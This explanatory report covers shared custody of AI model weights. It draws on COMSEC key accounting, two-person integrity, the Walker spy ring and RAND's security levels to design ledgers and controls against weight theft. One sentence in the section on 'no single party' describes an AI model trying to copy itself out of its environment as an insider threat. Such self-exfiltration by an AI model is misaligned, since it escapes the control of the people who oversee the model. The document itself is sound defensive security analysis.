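# Shared custody of AI model weights: lessons from COMSEC custodians, two-person integrity and software escrow

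## Model weights, the parties that handle them, and what counts as copying

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that training produces, billions of them and perhaps trillions in the largest models. They determine how the model responds to any input, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Under shared custody, nobody can take a usable copy of the weights alone, because access requires several people, organisations or machines to act together. Institutions already guard other assets this way. In communications security (COMSEC), the US government's system for protecting and accounting for cryptographic keys, a named custodian is responsible for the keys in each account, and a rule of two-person integrity forbids anyone to be alone with Top Secret keys. Software suppliers deposit source code with an escrow agent, a neutral holder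 who releases it to the customer only under agreed conditions. How much of this carries over to weights depends on their physical properties and on who has to handle them.

### What a thief gets

Training a model is expensive, but running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, gave estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those figures are for models from 2023, but the gap between the two costs is what makes weights worth stealing. Without the weights, anyone who wants the same capability has to assemble the data, computing power and algorithmic improvements again. A thief needs only enough hardware to run the weights and the model's architecture (the layout of the network),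 which RAND thought a thief might infer from the weights themselves.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Companies that keep their weights private run the model on machines they control, so they can refuse requests and ban accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, as saying that once users have a model's weights they can bypass its safeguards, which become "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models whose developers publish the weights, but the same applies to stolen models.

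The size of model weights helps the defender somewhat, because a large file takes longer to copy out. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending it takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, or about 93 days if the hardware limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second. The weight key, which decrypts a stored copy of the weights, is typically only 256 bits (32 bytes) long. It can be sent in less than a millisecond even at the slower rate, and a person could write it down.

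RAND therefore included hardware-enforced limits on output rate among its stronger measures, though the experts it interviewed disagreed heatedly about whether such limits work and how much they hinder legitimate use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit industry task force, puts a physical bandwidth limit around each weight enclave, an isolated network segment for systems that need direct access to the weights. Such a limit slows the theft of the large weight file but does not protect the key.

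The owner of a compromised key can generate a new one, encrypt the data again under it and stop using the old one. Stolen weights can't be revoked, because the numbers are themselves the asset. The developer can train another model at full cost, but the thief's copy will still work. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and about a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

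The trade publication SecurityWeek observed that an intruder can copy model weights without altering the original, so the owner may never discover the theft.

### What counts as a copy

RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, terms that cover quite different events. In the simplest case, a readable copy of the weights ends up somewhere their owners never approved. The copy need not be exact. Rounding each parameter from one byte to half a byte halves the file's size and often reduces quality only slightly, so a thief who takes a 500-gigabyte rounded copy of a trillion-parameter model has, for practical purposes, stolen the model.

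An encrypted file is harder to classify because it is useless until its holder obtains the weight key, and then it is a full copy. Replacing the key after a compromise helps only against people who have not yet taken the file, because the old key still opens the old file. Custodians therefore have to keep track of both the encrypted files and the keys. Fragments pose a similar problem, since large models run across many chips that each hold a part, and anyone who collects all the parts has the model.

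Mimicry requires no access to the weights. In distillation, an attacker sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Dividing custody does not prevent this, although limits on the number of queries may slow it. Custody also does not protect know-how, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that this knowledge exists in source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of it. Weights, by comparison, are a single digital artifact, which is the main reason to think custody rules could work for them.

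Every server that runs the model loads a copy of the weights, and operators keep backups. RAND advised developers to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, since a forgotten copy with weaker protection defeats the protection of the rest. According to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A custody rule cannot forbid copying, because running the model requires it, but it can require more than one party to approve any copy in a new place or in readable form.

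### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest are stored on a disk or backup tape, data in transit are moving over a network or in a vehicle, and data in use are in a processor's memory or circuits while it works on them. Encryption protects the first two states well, because a thief who takes an encrypted disk or taps an encrypted line can't read the data without the key.

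Weights are hardest to protect while they are in use. To answer a question, a chip multiplies representations of the input by the weights billions of times, and an ordinary chip cannot do this arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the weights have to be decrypted first. Whoever controls the machine may then be able to read them from its memory, unless the processor has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues propose, data arrive encrypted and are decrypted only inside the AI chip. The numbers are still unencrypted in the chip's cores and memory during computation, so the draft also calls for physical tamper protection there.

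The weight key has to be kept somewhere too, and the usual place is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. HSMs are built for small secrets and are too slow to decrypt a terabyte. Operators commonly keep a master key inside the HSM and use it to encrypt the weight key. Loading the model then goes as follows:

1. A server sends the encrypted weight key to the HSM and asks for decryption.
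2. The HSM checks that the request carries the required approvals.
3. If it does, the HSM decrypts the 32 bytes with its master key and returns them over a protected channel.
4. The server uses the weight key to decrypt the weights into memory.

The master key never leaves the device, but the weight key does, and both the weight key and the weights end up on the server. People can attach almost any custody rule to the second step, such as requiring two approvers or approvers from different organisations. After the fourth step, however, the rule no longer protects the weights, and their security depends on how well the server is protected. RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices specialised for machine learning, which had yet to be invented and would keep the weights themselves behind a narrow interface while the model runs.

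### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND study also introduced the scale used in the field to grade the protection of weights. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. SL1 systems stop amateurs, and SL2 systems stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. RAND left insiders out of SL2 but warned that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds insiders, criminal syndicates and industrial spies. Its measures include cutting the number of people with access, requiring several people to authorise sensitive operations, and giving staff software interfaces that let them use the weights but not easily copy them. SL4 and SL5 concern states. An SL4 system can likely withstand the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, the most capable of which can mount more than a hundred a year. RAND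 said only that an SL5 system could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 it judged this level not yet achievable and likely to require help from the national security community.

The scale is based on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Thiergart and colleagues have since described the attacker at the top level as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

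RAND addressed its recommendations to AI developers defending their own systems. It also considered on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently, but a developer's staff rules and network limits apply only within its own network. They do not cover weights that the developer supplies to a government.

### Developer, cloud host and government customer

Up to three organisations handle the weights when a government uses a frontier model. The developer trained the model and keeps the original weights. The cloud host owns data centres and rents out the machines in them. The government customer wants to use the model, often on information it may not send to anyone else's ordinary servers. Each can hold the weights physically, by having the disk or chip in its building, or logically, by having the accounts, permissions or keys that make the weights readable.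 Often one organisation holds them physically and another holds them logically. For example, a host may own every disk that stores the encrypted weights but be unable to decrypt them, while a developer hundreds of miles away can do so with a key.

| Party | Model hosted in a commercial cloud | Model installed on the government's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Original weights; usually a say over which versions run | Original weights; the delivered copy until handover |
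| Cloud host | Buildings, servers, disks with the encrypted weights, administrator accounts for the underlying machines, often the key service | Nothing, or a part in the installation |
| Government customer | User accounts, questions and answers, sometimes control of a key | Building, machine, disks and administrator accounts |

Real cases do not fit the table neatly. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A Vox article of April 2026, quoted in the forum post *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the model o3 to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory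 (2025), by late August o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, as a shared resource for researchers at several nuclear weapons laboratories.

The guards and briefcases protected the weights from outsiders in transit, but could not affect what happened once the weights were on a machine in the customer's building, where the computer's administrators work. "The customer" is a simplification, since a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration. Counting organisations requires judging which of them have separate management and separate interests.

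### Three meanings of "no single party"

People who say that no single party should be able to copy the weights may mean any of three things, and a safeguard that achieves one does not necessarily achieve the others.

When people say that nobody can copy a model's weights, they often mean that no single person can. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists limiting the number of people who can "unilaterally access model weights" as one aim, and proposes building interfaces good enough for researchers to work through instead. RAND's experts disagreed about how small the group with access had to be. Some insisted on the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Requiring two people for every sensitive step guards against a disgruntled engineer acting alone and makes bribery harder, but it does little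 if both people work for the same company and their employer tells them to make the copy.

The developer's management, the host's management or a government agency might decide on its own, openly or secretly, to take or keep a copy that the other parties never agreed to. RAND added that organisations in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home would find it considerably harder to secure their weights. To guard against such a decision, the two approvers have to work for different employers, preferably ones with something to lose from each other's misconduct.

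The remaining possibility is a single machine or administrator account. Suppose the developer, the host and the customer must all approve before an HSM releases the weight key, but the weights then sit decrypted on a server where one administrator account can read all of memory. An intruder who steals that account's password can copy the weights without anyone's approval. The intruder could also be an AI model. Thiergart and colleagues classify a model that tries to copy itself out of its environment as a kind of insider threat, and a rule about how many people must be present does not apply to software already running on the server.

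Among established custody models, COMSEC accounting and two-person integrity mainly address the risk from a single person, while escrow and splitting a key between organisations address the risk from a single organisation. The candidate methods for addressing the risk from a single machine are newer and mostly technical, such as releasing the key only to hardware that supplies signed evidence of the software it runs, or spreading the computation so that no participant has the whole model.

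## COMSEC accounts: how a custodian keeps track of cryptographic keys

As with model weights, anyone who reads a cryptographic key can use it, and reading it leaves no mark. The US government manages this risk largely through bookkeeping. The Department of Defense's *COMSEC Supplement to Industrial Security Manual for Safeguarding Classified Information* (1988) defined COMSEC accounting as the procedures that document control of an item from its origin to its destruction or other final disposition. A custodian receives, transfers, safeguards and destroys the account's items. Many current manuals call the custodian an "account manager".

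The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) gives a sample label for an item of key material, with short title USKAT D 2333, edition BC and serial number 18. Suppose the item is a paper list of settings for a cipher machine, valid for one month and classified Secret. Many people handle it as it moves through the system, and nearly all of them sign for it.

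### The account and the people around it

The list can go only to a unit that has a COMSEC account with its own number. Under the U.S. Army's *Techniques for Communications Security* (2020), the unit's commander appoints a primary custodian and at least one alternate, who must first complete two courses. An account that holds Top Secret material needs a primary and three alternates, partly because nobody may be alone with such keys. Appointments must be in writing. Under a Defense Department checklist of December 2025, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2025), inspectors look for a current appointment letter or, if the unit borrows its keys from another account, for the person who signed for them.

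People other than the custodian control much of what happens to a key. A central office of record opens and closes accounts, registers the custodians and keeps its own record of the material each account receives. A controlling authority decides how long a key stays valid and when to replace it. A security officer archives the audit data from the computer that manages electronic keys, and the U.S. Army bars that officer from every other role in the key management system.

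However, the separation is incomplete, because the custodian may also administer that computer and may order the keys that the account receives.

### From delivery to destruction

The National Security Agency (NSA) produces the list and assigns it an accounting code that sets the minimum level of record-keeping. The U.S. Navy uses five codes, and the U.S. Army sets the inventory intervals shown here.

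| Code | Type of item | Who keeps track of it | Routine inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical | Central office, by serial number | Every six months |
| 2 | Physical | Central office, by quantity | Every six months |
| 4 | Physical | The account, by quantity, after reporting receipt | Every year |
| 6 | Electronic key | Central office | Every six months |
| 7 | Electronic key | The account that generated it | Every year |

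The code determines how a unit counts an item and is independent of the item's classification, which determines how the unit stores and handles it. Even an unclassified item can therefore carry code 1. Suppose the list also has code 1.

When the list moves from one account to another, a transfer report goes with it, normally on Standard Form 153 (SF 153), the COMSEC Material Report. The receiving custodian signs for the list, and the central office then charges it to the new account. The Navy calls this a continuous chain of custody receipts. The list stays in storage with "reserve" status until its month arrives, when it becomes "effective".

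Before issuing the list to the people who operate the cipher machine, the custodian checks that each recipient has the right clearance, needs the material and has an approved place to store it. The recipient compares the item with the SF 153, checks that an unsealed document has all its pages, initials any corrections and signs the form. For Top Secret material, a second authorised person also signs. The signed form is a hand receipt, and the Army requires the user to sign a new one after two years at most. The user is then responsible for protecting the list, but the custodian still has to account for it to the central office.

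Every six months the custodian counts the items with codes 1, 2 and 6 and reconciles the result with the central office's records. Users count far more often. According to an older Navy training text reprinted by TPub, a website of military course material, the incoming watch supervisor and a witness count everything at the station at each change of watch and check the pages of open packages. A list missing from a watch station would therefore be noticed within hours, but one taken from the reserve stock could go unnoticed until the next six-monthly count.

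Each edition of a key is also used for a fixed period. The Navy retires a monthly key tape on the first day of the following month, and ten-day material on the 11th, 21st and 31st. It calls this supersession. The main security benefit is that it limits the number of messages any one lost key exposes. The custodian should destroy the old list within 12 hours. Two people with the right clearance, a destruction official and a witness, must both be present throughout the destruction, and they then prepare a report.

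Anyone who finds something wrong has to report it. The U.S. Army's reportable incidents include lost material, improper destruction, possible tampering, unauthorised access and material that turns up without a record. The report goes to the controlling authority and to counterintelligence, among others, and an Army monitoring office notifies the NSA. If a network's key is compromised, the controlling authority warns everyone who uses it and advises the commander, who decides whether to order an emergency supersession, in which the users change to a new key. An adversary who has the old key can still read messages recorded before the change, but not messages sent after it.

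A single outside office, the Communications Security Logistics Activity, audits and inspects every Army COMSEC account every 24 months. It usually gives about 45 days' notice, though it can arrive unannounced (Hernandez 2025, *The Army's Communications Security audit and inspection program*). According to an older Army course text, TPub's *Comsec Account Audits*, an audit consists of a physical inventory of everything charged to the account and a check of the account's records and procedures.

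All these checks compare objects with paperwork. They can reveal that an item is missing, that a signature is absent, or that someone has an item no account ever received. In the last case, the Navy requires a report that brings the item into the system. The checks cannot detect that someone has copied a key list and put it back, because the objects and the paperwork still match.

### The Walker spy ring

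John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold cryptographic material to the Soviet Union for about 18 years. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024), he did so while he was a crypto custodian in Norfolk, Virginia, and continued after he retired, earning an estimated $1 million. For part of that time, he was selling material while the Navy had him appointed to look after the keys.

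USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), a reprinted magazine history, dates his first theft to October 1967, when he made a photocopy at headquarters and carried it out in his pocket. Another account from the U.S. Naval Institute describes him supplying key-list cards from January 1968.

That same month, North Korea captured the American spy ship Pueblo and, with it, the KW-7, US forces' most widely used cipher machine. The armed services had always assumed that a captured machine would be useless to the Soviets without the key lists. The NSA kept a modified KW-7 in service and, according to the history site Station HYPO, relied on daily key changes to keep it secure. Those changes would have limited the damage from a single lost list, but they did not help against someone who could copy each new one. A custodian could also copy the editions still in reserve.

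Because the lists expired, the Soviets needed a steady supply, and Walker needed a source after he left the Navy. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *Jerry Whitworth is a zero at the bone. He believes in nothing* (2015) dates Walker's retirement to 31 July 1976, when Jerry Whitworth, a radioman and former student of his, was already passing him material. From June 1976 Whitworth supervised the use of cryptographic equipment on the aircraft carrier Constellation. In 1978 he moved to the supply ship Niagara Falls as classified material systems custodian, then the Navy's title for a COMSEC custodian. Station HYPO reports that he photographed technical manuals for two cipher systems, and code lists and publications for five more.

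Judge Boochever recounted on appeal that prosecutors had accused Whitworth of selling material through Walker between 1975 and 1984. The appeals court upheld Whitworth's 365-year sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* concluded that the ring had enabled the Soviet Union to decipher secure US Navy communications from 1967 to 1984.

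Inventories did not reveal the copying because nothing was missing. A thief could photocopy or photograph a key list and return the original to the safe with the same serial number and all its pages. At the end of the month it covered, two people could watch its destruction and sign an accurate report. When the thief was also the custodian, he did the counting himself, but an honest custodian would have got the same result.

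Laura Heath, an Army major, examined part of the case in a 2005 master's thesis on the Fleet Broadcasting System, which carried operational orders to ships at sea. In her abstract, reprinted in Whitecaps' *Masters Thesis Analysis of Spy Case* (2005), she called the auditing methods "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying". She covered only one system in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but her criticism applies to any audit that counts objects.

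Heath also found that personnel investigations were cursory, far too many people had access to keys, and responsibility was spread over many organisations, which left gaps between them. The last finding raises a concern for shared custody, which spreads responsibility on purpose. If a developer, a cloud host and a government customer each kept a separate list of copies of the weights, a copy could drop off one list without appearing on another.

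The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, and he blamed his ex-wife, Barbara, for his exposure. The Army now also has measures aimed at the people who handle keys, such as random counterintelligence polygraph tests for everyone in its cryptographic access programme. It can also send keys in encrypted form, so that fewer people handle readable ones.

### A ledger for one model release

A developer could account for weights in much the same way. Suppose it completes a one-terabyte model, release R7, and authorises five encrypted copies. Each copy has its own weight key, so the five files differ even though they contain the same model. Each file also has its own hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the contents and that comes out differently if even one bit changes. The copy number and the hash do the work of the short title and serial number. An office that holds none of the copies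 keeps the ledger. Six months after the release it might look like this, with invented names and dates:

| Copy | Named holder | Location | Receipt signed | Hash check, 1 September | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Osei, developer | Offline backup vault | 2 March | Match | Reserve |
| 2 | Lindqvist, developer | Developer's weight enclave | 2 March | Match | In use |
| 3 | Moreno, cloud host | First data centre | 9 March | Match | In use |
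| 4 | Takahashi, cloud host | Second data centre | 9 March | Not due | Deleted 14 June; witness Lindqvist |
| 5 | Ferrell, government customer | Customer's own machine | 20 March | No answer | Incident opened 1 September |

When a copy arrives, its holder computes the file's hash and signs the receipt only if the hash matches the ledger. This replaces the page check. For the inventory, the office sends a random number that it has never used before, and the holder returns the hash of that number and the file combined, which nobody can compute without the file. Asking for the original hash again wouldn't work, because a holder who had lost the file could copy it from the old receipt. The office can prepare a stock of numbers and correct answers before it ships each copy, so it doesn't have to keep the files.

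The six-month interval suits paper in safes, but the office could check weights every week. At two gigabytes a second, a storage system can read a terabyte in a little over eight minutes.

This system handles problems like Copy 5 well. The office knows who signed for the file, where it should be and when it last gave a correct answer, and it can refuse further requests for that copy's weight key while someone investigates. That protects the model if Ferrell's disk has gone missing with only the encrypted file on it, but not if someone has already used the key to decrypt the weights.

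Deleting copy 4 means destroying the weight key. The U.S. Army accepts this method for encrypted keys, which users may destroy by overwriting every copy of the key that encrypts them. It suits weights because large storage systems automatically make replicas and backups, and a witness who watches an operator delete one file can't tell whether the others remain. Takahashi and Lindqvist can instead watch the HSM erase the key. They work for different organisations, so neither employer could fake the deletion alone.

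They still can't be sure that no other copy of the key exists. Anyone who recorded the key on a server while the model was loading can open any surviving file. Army units have a similar problem with keys sent by e-mail, because the encrypted package stays in the recipient's mailbox and on the workstation. The Army therefore asks for detailed procedures for destroying those copies.

Most of the paperwork carries over to weights with little change. A developer can appoint custodians in writing, have someone else keep the central record, and require a signature whenever a copy changes hands and approval whenever a new copy is made. The Navy has a similar approval rule for keys. Loading a physical key into its key-management computer for transfer outside the account counts as reproduction and needs the controlling authority's approval.

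This discipline would be most useful against forgotten copies, such as those on researchers' laptops, because a count every six months would at least make someone ask where all the copies were. It would also make it harder for an organisation to keep a copy after agreeing to delete it, because one of its own employees would have to sign a false report in front of an outsider.

### Copying and supersession

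Suppose that in July an administrator at the cloud host copies the decrypted weights from a server's memory. On 1 September Moreno's file still produces the correct hash, and the ledger shows a match for copy 3. As with Walker's photocopy, checking more often wouldn't help, because the hash proves only that the holder still has the file. The stolen copy wouldn't identify the culprit either, because the five encrypted files, though different, all decrypt to the same numbers.

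The Navy's numbering rules reflect this limit. Among electronic keys, only those marked "copy none, move once" get an individual accounting number. Others can be numbered zero, because a serial number can't identify a single item once that item can be copied. Model weights can't follow a "copy none" rule while servers are running the model.

The ledger's office therefore has to decide whether the servers' working copies need entries. If they do, every restart of a model that runs on several hundred servers would create a new batch of entries, and software would have to sign the receipts. The U.S. Army requires an account to track a key once it is decrypted, unless the key sits in a machine from which nobody can extract it in readable form. By analogy, the ledger could leave out servers that hide the weights even from their own administrators and list every copy on the rest. But the ledger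 would then be only as reliable as the claim that those servers can't leak the weights, which a custodian can't verify by counting copies.

Under another Army rule, a package of encrypted keys needs no further accounting once the recipient has decrypted it. That is reasonable for keys, which soon expire, but it would be dangerous for weights. Weights have no expiry date, so the ledger has to track every encrypted file until its key is gone.

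The biggest difference between keys and weights is supersession, the scheduled replacement of keys. Because keys expired, Walker's ring had to keep stealing them for almost two decades and find a successor when he retired, and it risked getting caught each time. A thief has to steal a model's weights only once. The stolen copy loses value only as other models overtake it, which nobody can schedule the way the Navy schedules the end of a key tape.

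As a result, an incident report is less useful for weights than for keys. A prompt report about a key lets the controlling authority cut off the adversary, and each day saved protects a day's messages. A report about a missing encrypted weight file may still come in time if the file's key is safe. Once a readable copy has left, a report can only help investigators find the thief and stop a second theft. The most important controls for weights are therefore those that act before anyone can make a readable copy.

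## Two-person integrity for cryptographic keys and nuclear weapons

John Walker could photocopy key lists because he had them to himself. Two-person integrity bars custodians of any rank or clearance from being alone with the keys, so a thief needs either an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Unlike an inventory, a second person can stop the copying as it happens.

### What counts as two people

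The U.S. Air Force's *Communications Security (COMSEC) User Requirements* (1997) defined two-person integrity as a storage and handling system that prohibits individual access to certain keys. It required at least two authorised people who knew the procedures and could detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task. A guard with a Top Secret clearance who has never seen anyone load a key into a cipher machine doesn't count as the second person, because he can't tell a routine step from a theft.

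The Air Force applied the rule to everything users did with Top Secret keys, including storing, carrying, loading and destroying them, and to the machines that generated such keys.

A no-lone zone is less strict than two-person integrity. The Air Force set one up around any cipher equipment that held a Top Secret key in physical form, such as a printed list or a tray of wired plugs. Two authorised people had to be in the same area as the equipment, but they did not have to handle it together. Two operators could therefore do different work in the same room while the machine ran. They still had to change the key together, because two-person integrity always applied to loading and reloading.

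The armed forces guard nuclear weapons by the same principle, usually called the two-person concept or two-person rule. The Defense Department's definition, which closely resembles that of two-person integrity, requires at least two authorised people to be present at all times, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The rule guards against different harms, since someone alone with a key list might read it, while someone alone with a weapon might damage it, steal a part or tamper with its safety devices. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wrote that the rule was routine in handling nuclear weapons and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards used three people (Bunn 2004, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*).

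Codes for nuclear weapons have their own rules. The Air Force's instructions for Top Secret keys excluded the sealed codes that authenticate launch orders and the codes that unlock the weapons. The U.S. Navy's *EKMS-1B* also separately addresses the units that hold the sealed codes, which it describes as "two-person controlled".

The requirement was weaker for ordinary Top Secret documents. According to *Security Checks*, a Navy training text, one employee could be left alone briefly during normal duty hours, and the two people did not need equal access. A brief absence is long enough to photograph a key list, so this version would have done little against a thief like Walker.

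### Two locks and two lists of names

A Top Secret key tape leaves the NSA in a sealed canister. Under the Air Force's rules, one person with the right clearance and cryptographic access could carry the sealed canister across a base alone. When it arrived, a second person had to inspect the packaging for tampering and write the result on the receipt. Once someone had opened the packaging, two people had to carry the tape and both sign for it. The seal replaced the second person during the journey because it would show if the courier had opened the canister, though it couldn't prevent this.

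The unit stored the tape behind two combination locks, and no one person could open both. At least one lock had to be built in, for example into a vault door or a safe drawer. The unit also had to record in writing who knew each combination.

Suppose Adeyemi, Brandt and Castillo know the first combination, and Dunne, Eriksen and Farouk know the second. Nine pairs can open the safe, which allows for some absences through holidays and illness. Adeyemi and Brandt can't open it together because they know the same combination. Whoever draws up the lists therefore decides which people could conspire successfully, and can put close friends, or a supervisor and his subordinate, on the same list.

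The arrangement fails if anyone learns both combinations. Someone might watch a colleague turn the dial, or a manager might move Brandt to the second list and forget to change the first lock. The emergency record is another weak point. The Air Force required each unit to keep a central record of its combinations, with each combination in its own package, in a container approved for Top Secret storage. Anyone who could open that container alone could learn both combinations by breaking open two packages.

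Two-person integrity also requires more staff. A week has 168 hours, so staffing a post around the clock with one person takes at least five people working 40 hours each, and staffing it with two takes at least nine, before allowing for leave. The Air Force therefore made exceptions. A unit deployed in the field could keep Top Secret keys in a field safe with one padlock or, if it had no safe, have someone carry them. Headquarters could also grant waivers, though the Air Force suggested that changing work schedules might make a waiver unnecessary. If anyone spent time alone with such a key without a waiver, it was a reportable incident.

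Everyone on the rota also had to join the cryptographic access programme, even in the field, where the two-person rule no longer applied. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program monitors whether people with access to nuclear weapons remain trustworthy and stable. Screening is meant to keep corrupt people out of the pairs, and pairing limits what any who get through can do.

### How the Walker case changed the rules for codes

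For much of Walker's career, the Defense Department watched the people who handled nuclear weapons more closely than the people who handled its codes. Until 1975, it formally authorised everyone with access to cryptographic material and had them sign a statement about their special responsibilities. It dropped the programme that year because it judged that the paperwork for hundreds of thousands of employees outweighed the small benefit. Walker had by then been selling keys for about seven years, so the signed statements had evidently done little to stop him.

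In June 1985, a month after Walker's arrest, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger set up the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices. Its November report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), found that the department had no special eligibility rules for people who handled cryptographic material, despite its "transcendent importance to an adversary". Only people with access to nuclear weapons were formally monitored for trustworthiness and stability. Guidry (1985), in *Codes protected poorly, Pentagon panel warns*, wrote in the Baltimore Sun that the services had no special controls to keep their codes secret. That was an overstatement, because the services did require receipts and inventories, but it fairly described how they chose the people who handled the codes.

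The commission unanimously recommended a new access programme for cryptographic staff, who would have to agree to a polygraph examination on request. It also recommended that employees not work alone where Top Secret material was used or stored, unless their department granted a waiver. For photocopying classified documents, it suggested having designated clerks run the copying rooms, controlling the keys to the rooms, or requiring two people at the machine.

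By 1997 the Air Force required both the access programme and two-person integrity for Top Secret keys. It explained that a person alone with a key has more opportunities to handle, copy, remove or keep it without permission, and that a lost key endangers all the information it protects.

The rule would have made it harder for Walker to photocopy Top Secret key lists, but it didn't cover Secret ones, which one person could still hold alone. A corrupt custodian can also sometimes find a willing colleague, as Walker did when he recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth.

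### How much a second person reduces the risk

How much a two-person rule reduces theft depends heavily on how often a corrupt custodian finds a corrupt colleague. As an invented example, suppose that 1 custodian in 1,000 is corrupt. If a second custodian is always present and his honesty is independent of the first's, the chance that both are corrupt is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or one in a million. The rule then appears to make theft a thousand times less likely.

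Suppose that a corrupt custodian recruits his partner, or chooses one who is already corrupt, 5% of the time. The chance that a given custodian is corrupt and has a corrupt partner is then 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. That is a twentieth of the risk with no partner, but fifty times the risk calculated for independent partners.

An honest partner may also fail to notice the theft. If *p* is the chance that a custodian is corrupt, *c* the chance that his partner joins in, and *m* the chance that an honest partner misses the theft, the risk that a given custodian steals a key undetected is

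*p* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*].

| Arrangement | *c* | *m* | Risk per custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No partner | – | – | 1 in 1,000 |
| Independent partner who notices everything | 0.1% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Partner sometimes recruited, otherwise notices everything | 5% | 0 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Partner sometimes recruited, misses one theft in ten | 5% | 10% | about 1 in 6,900 |
| Partner sometimes recruited, misses half | 5% | 50% | about 1 in 1,900 |

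With a partner who misses half of what happens, the rule less than halves the risk, though it nearly doubles the number of staff.

The risk also grows with the number of custodians. If an organisation has 20, each with a 0.1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If any two may work together, there are 190 possible pairs, and the chance that both members of at least one pair are corrupt is about 0.02%. Splitting the 20 people into two lists of ten, one for each lock, cuts the number of possible pairs to 100 and the chance to about 0.01%. If a corrupt custodian recruits a partner 5% of the time, the chance that some corrupt custodian has a partner is about 0.1%, and most of the benefit of splitting the lists is lost.

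All these risks grow over time. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear security, told Stanford News (2017) that events that are unlikely on any given day become highly probable over time. If the 20 posts change hands every three years, 120 people hold them over the 18 years that Walker spied, and the chance that at least one is corrupt rises to about 11%. The chance that one of them recruits a partner is about 0.6%.

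### Partners who join in

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if each custodian's honesty is independent of the other's. In 1984 two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired and killed her. Beant Singh was a long-serving guard and her personal favourite, while the other had only recently joined. Both were Sikhs, and earlier that year the government had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because it would damage her reputation as a secular leader.

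Excluding people by religion would have been unjust to the many loyal Sikh guards, and it's a poor general remedy, since nobody can list in advance every grievance that two colleagues might share. The case shows why we can't simply multiply the two probabilities. A single political event, pay cut or round of redundancies can turn two people at once, and so can a foreign intelligence service that recruits in one town.

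Partners may also be coerced into acting together. In Northern Ireland in 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. The thieves, dressed as policemen, went to the homes of two managers, took their families captive and forced the men to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. The two-manager rule made the crime harder to organise, because the thieves had to hold two families, but it did not prevent it.

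Bunn and Sagan cite an older RAND study of major crimes, which found that this kind of coercion frequently succeeds. Background checks can't help, because the people being coerced may be honest. It helps if outsiders can't work out which two people will be on duty, so a unit has reason to guard its lists of lock-holders and rotate the holders unpredictably.

In one database of thefts at guarded, non-nuclear facilities, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. The database doesn't include the rate per guard, so the figure can't be used in the formula for *p*. Still, it means that a security officer is no safer as the second person than anyone else.

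### Partners who don't look

Inattention is much more common than conspiracy. The 1985 commission noted that two witnesses had to sign a certificate for every destruction of Top Secret material, but it reported that many parts of the department neither followed nor enforced this and other destruction rules. An inspector can spot a missing signature, but cannot tell from a signed certificate whether the witnesses watched the destruction.

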